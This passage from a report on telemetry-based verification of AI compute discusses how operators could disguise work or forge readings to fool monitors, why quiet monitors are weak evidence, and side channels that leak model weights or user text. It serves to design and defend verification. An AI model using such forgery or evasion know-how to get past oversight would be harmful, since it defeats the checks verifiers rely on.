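| Always disguise the work | 5% | 0.6% |
| Disguise half the time and forge half the time | 51% | 5.5% |
| Always forge the readings perfectly | 97% | 10% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the same quiet result can be strong evidence about a tenant and no evidence about a competent forger. A verifier who applied the first row to a state would be badly overconfident. If it then cut back on inspections, it would be worse off than without the software.

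The silent failures in Kimpson's tests could have the same effect without forgery, and he concludes that "a quiet monitor is no evidence of a working one". Control tests can reveal many such faults, but they can't rule out forgery, because an operator might send true readings during the test and false ones afterward.

Harack and colleagues recommend combining imperfect methods so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. This works only if the methods fail for different reasons. Three classifiers that all read the operator's driver share a weakness, but a classifier and an independent electricity meter don't.

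### Privacy

Telemetry intrudes on privacy much less than code inspection does, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that this avoids many of the legal and commercial objections to monitoring.

But physical readings can reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and to reconstruct users' text from the way a mixture-of-experts model routed it. Kimpson and colleagues add that a program can infer the design of a model running on the same machine by reading power and energy counters. One reading a second should reveal far less than a detailed recording of electric current, but no one has measured how much less. A competitor with even coarse telemetry could learn when a company begins a large training run and how long it lasts.

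The operator could run the classifier inside its own data center and send out only the verdict. Baker and colleagues likewise want compliance tests to give only a yes or no by default. This protects the company's secrets but makes it easier for the operator to replace the classifier. Sending the raw readings to the verifier avoids that risk but reveals more information.

Alarms add to the loss of privacy, because each step of an investigation exposes more. The most intrusive step that Baker and colleagues consider is having the verifier's staff read the operator's code directly. An honest company with many false alarms could therefore lose more secrets through the investigations than through the telemetry.
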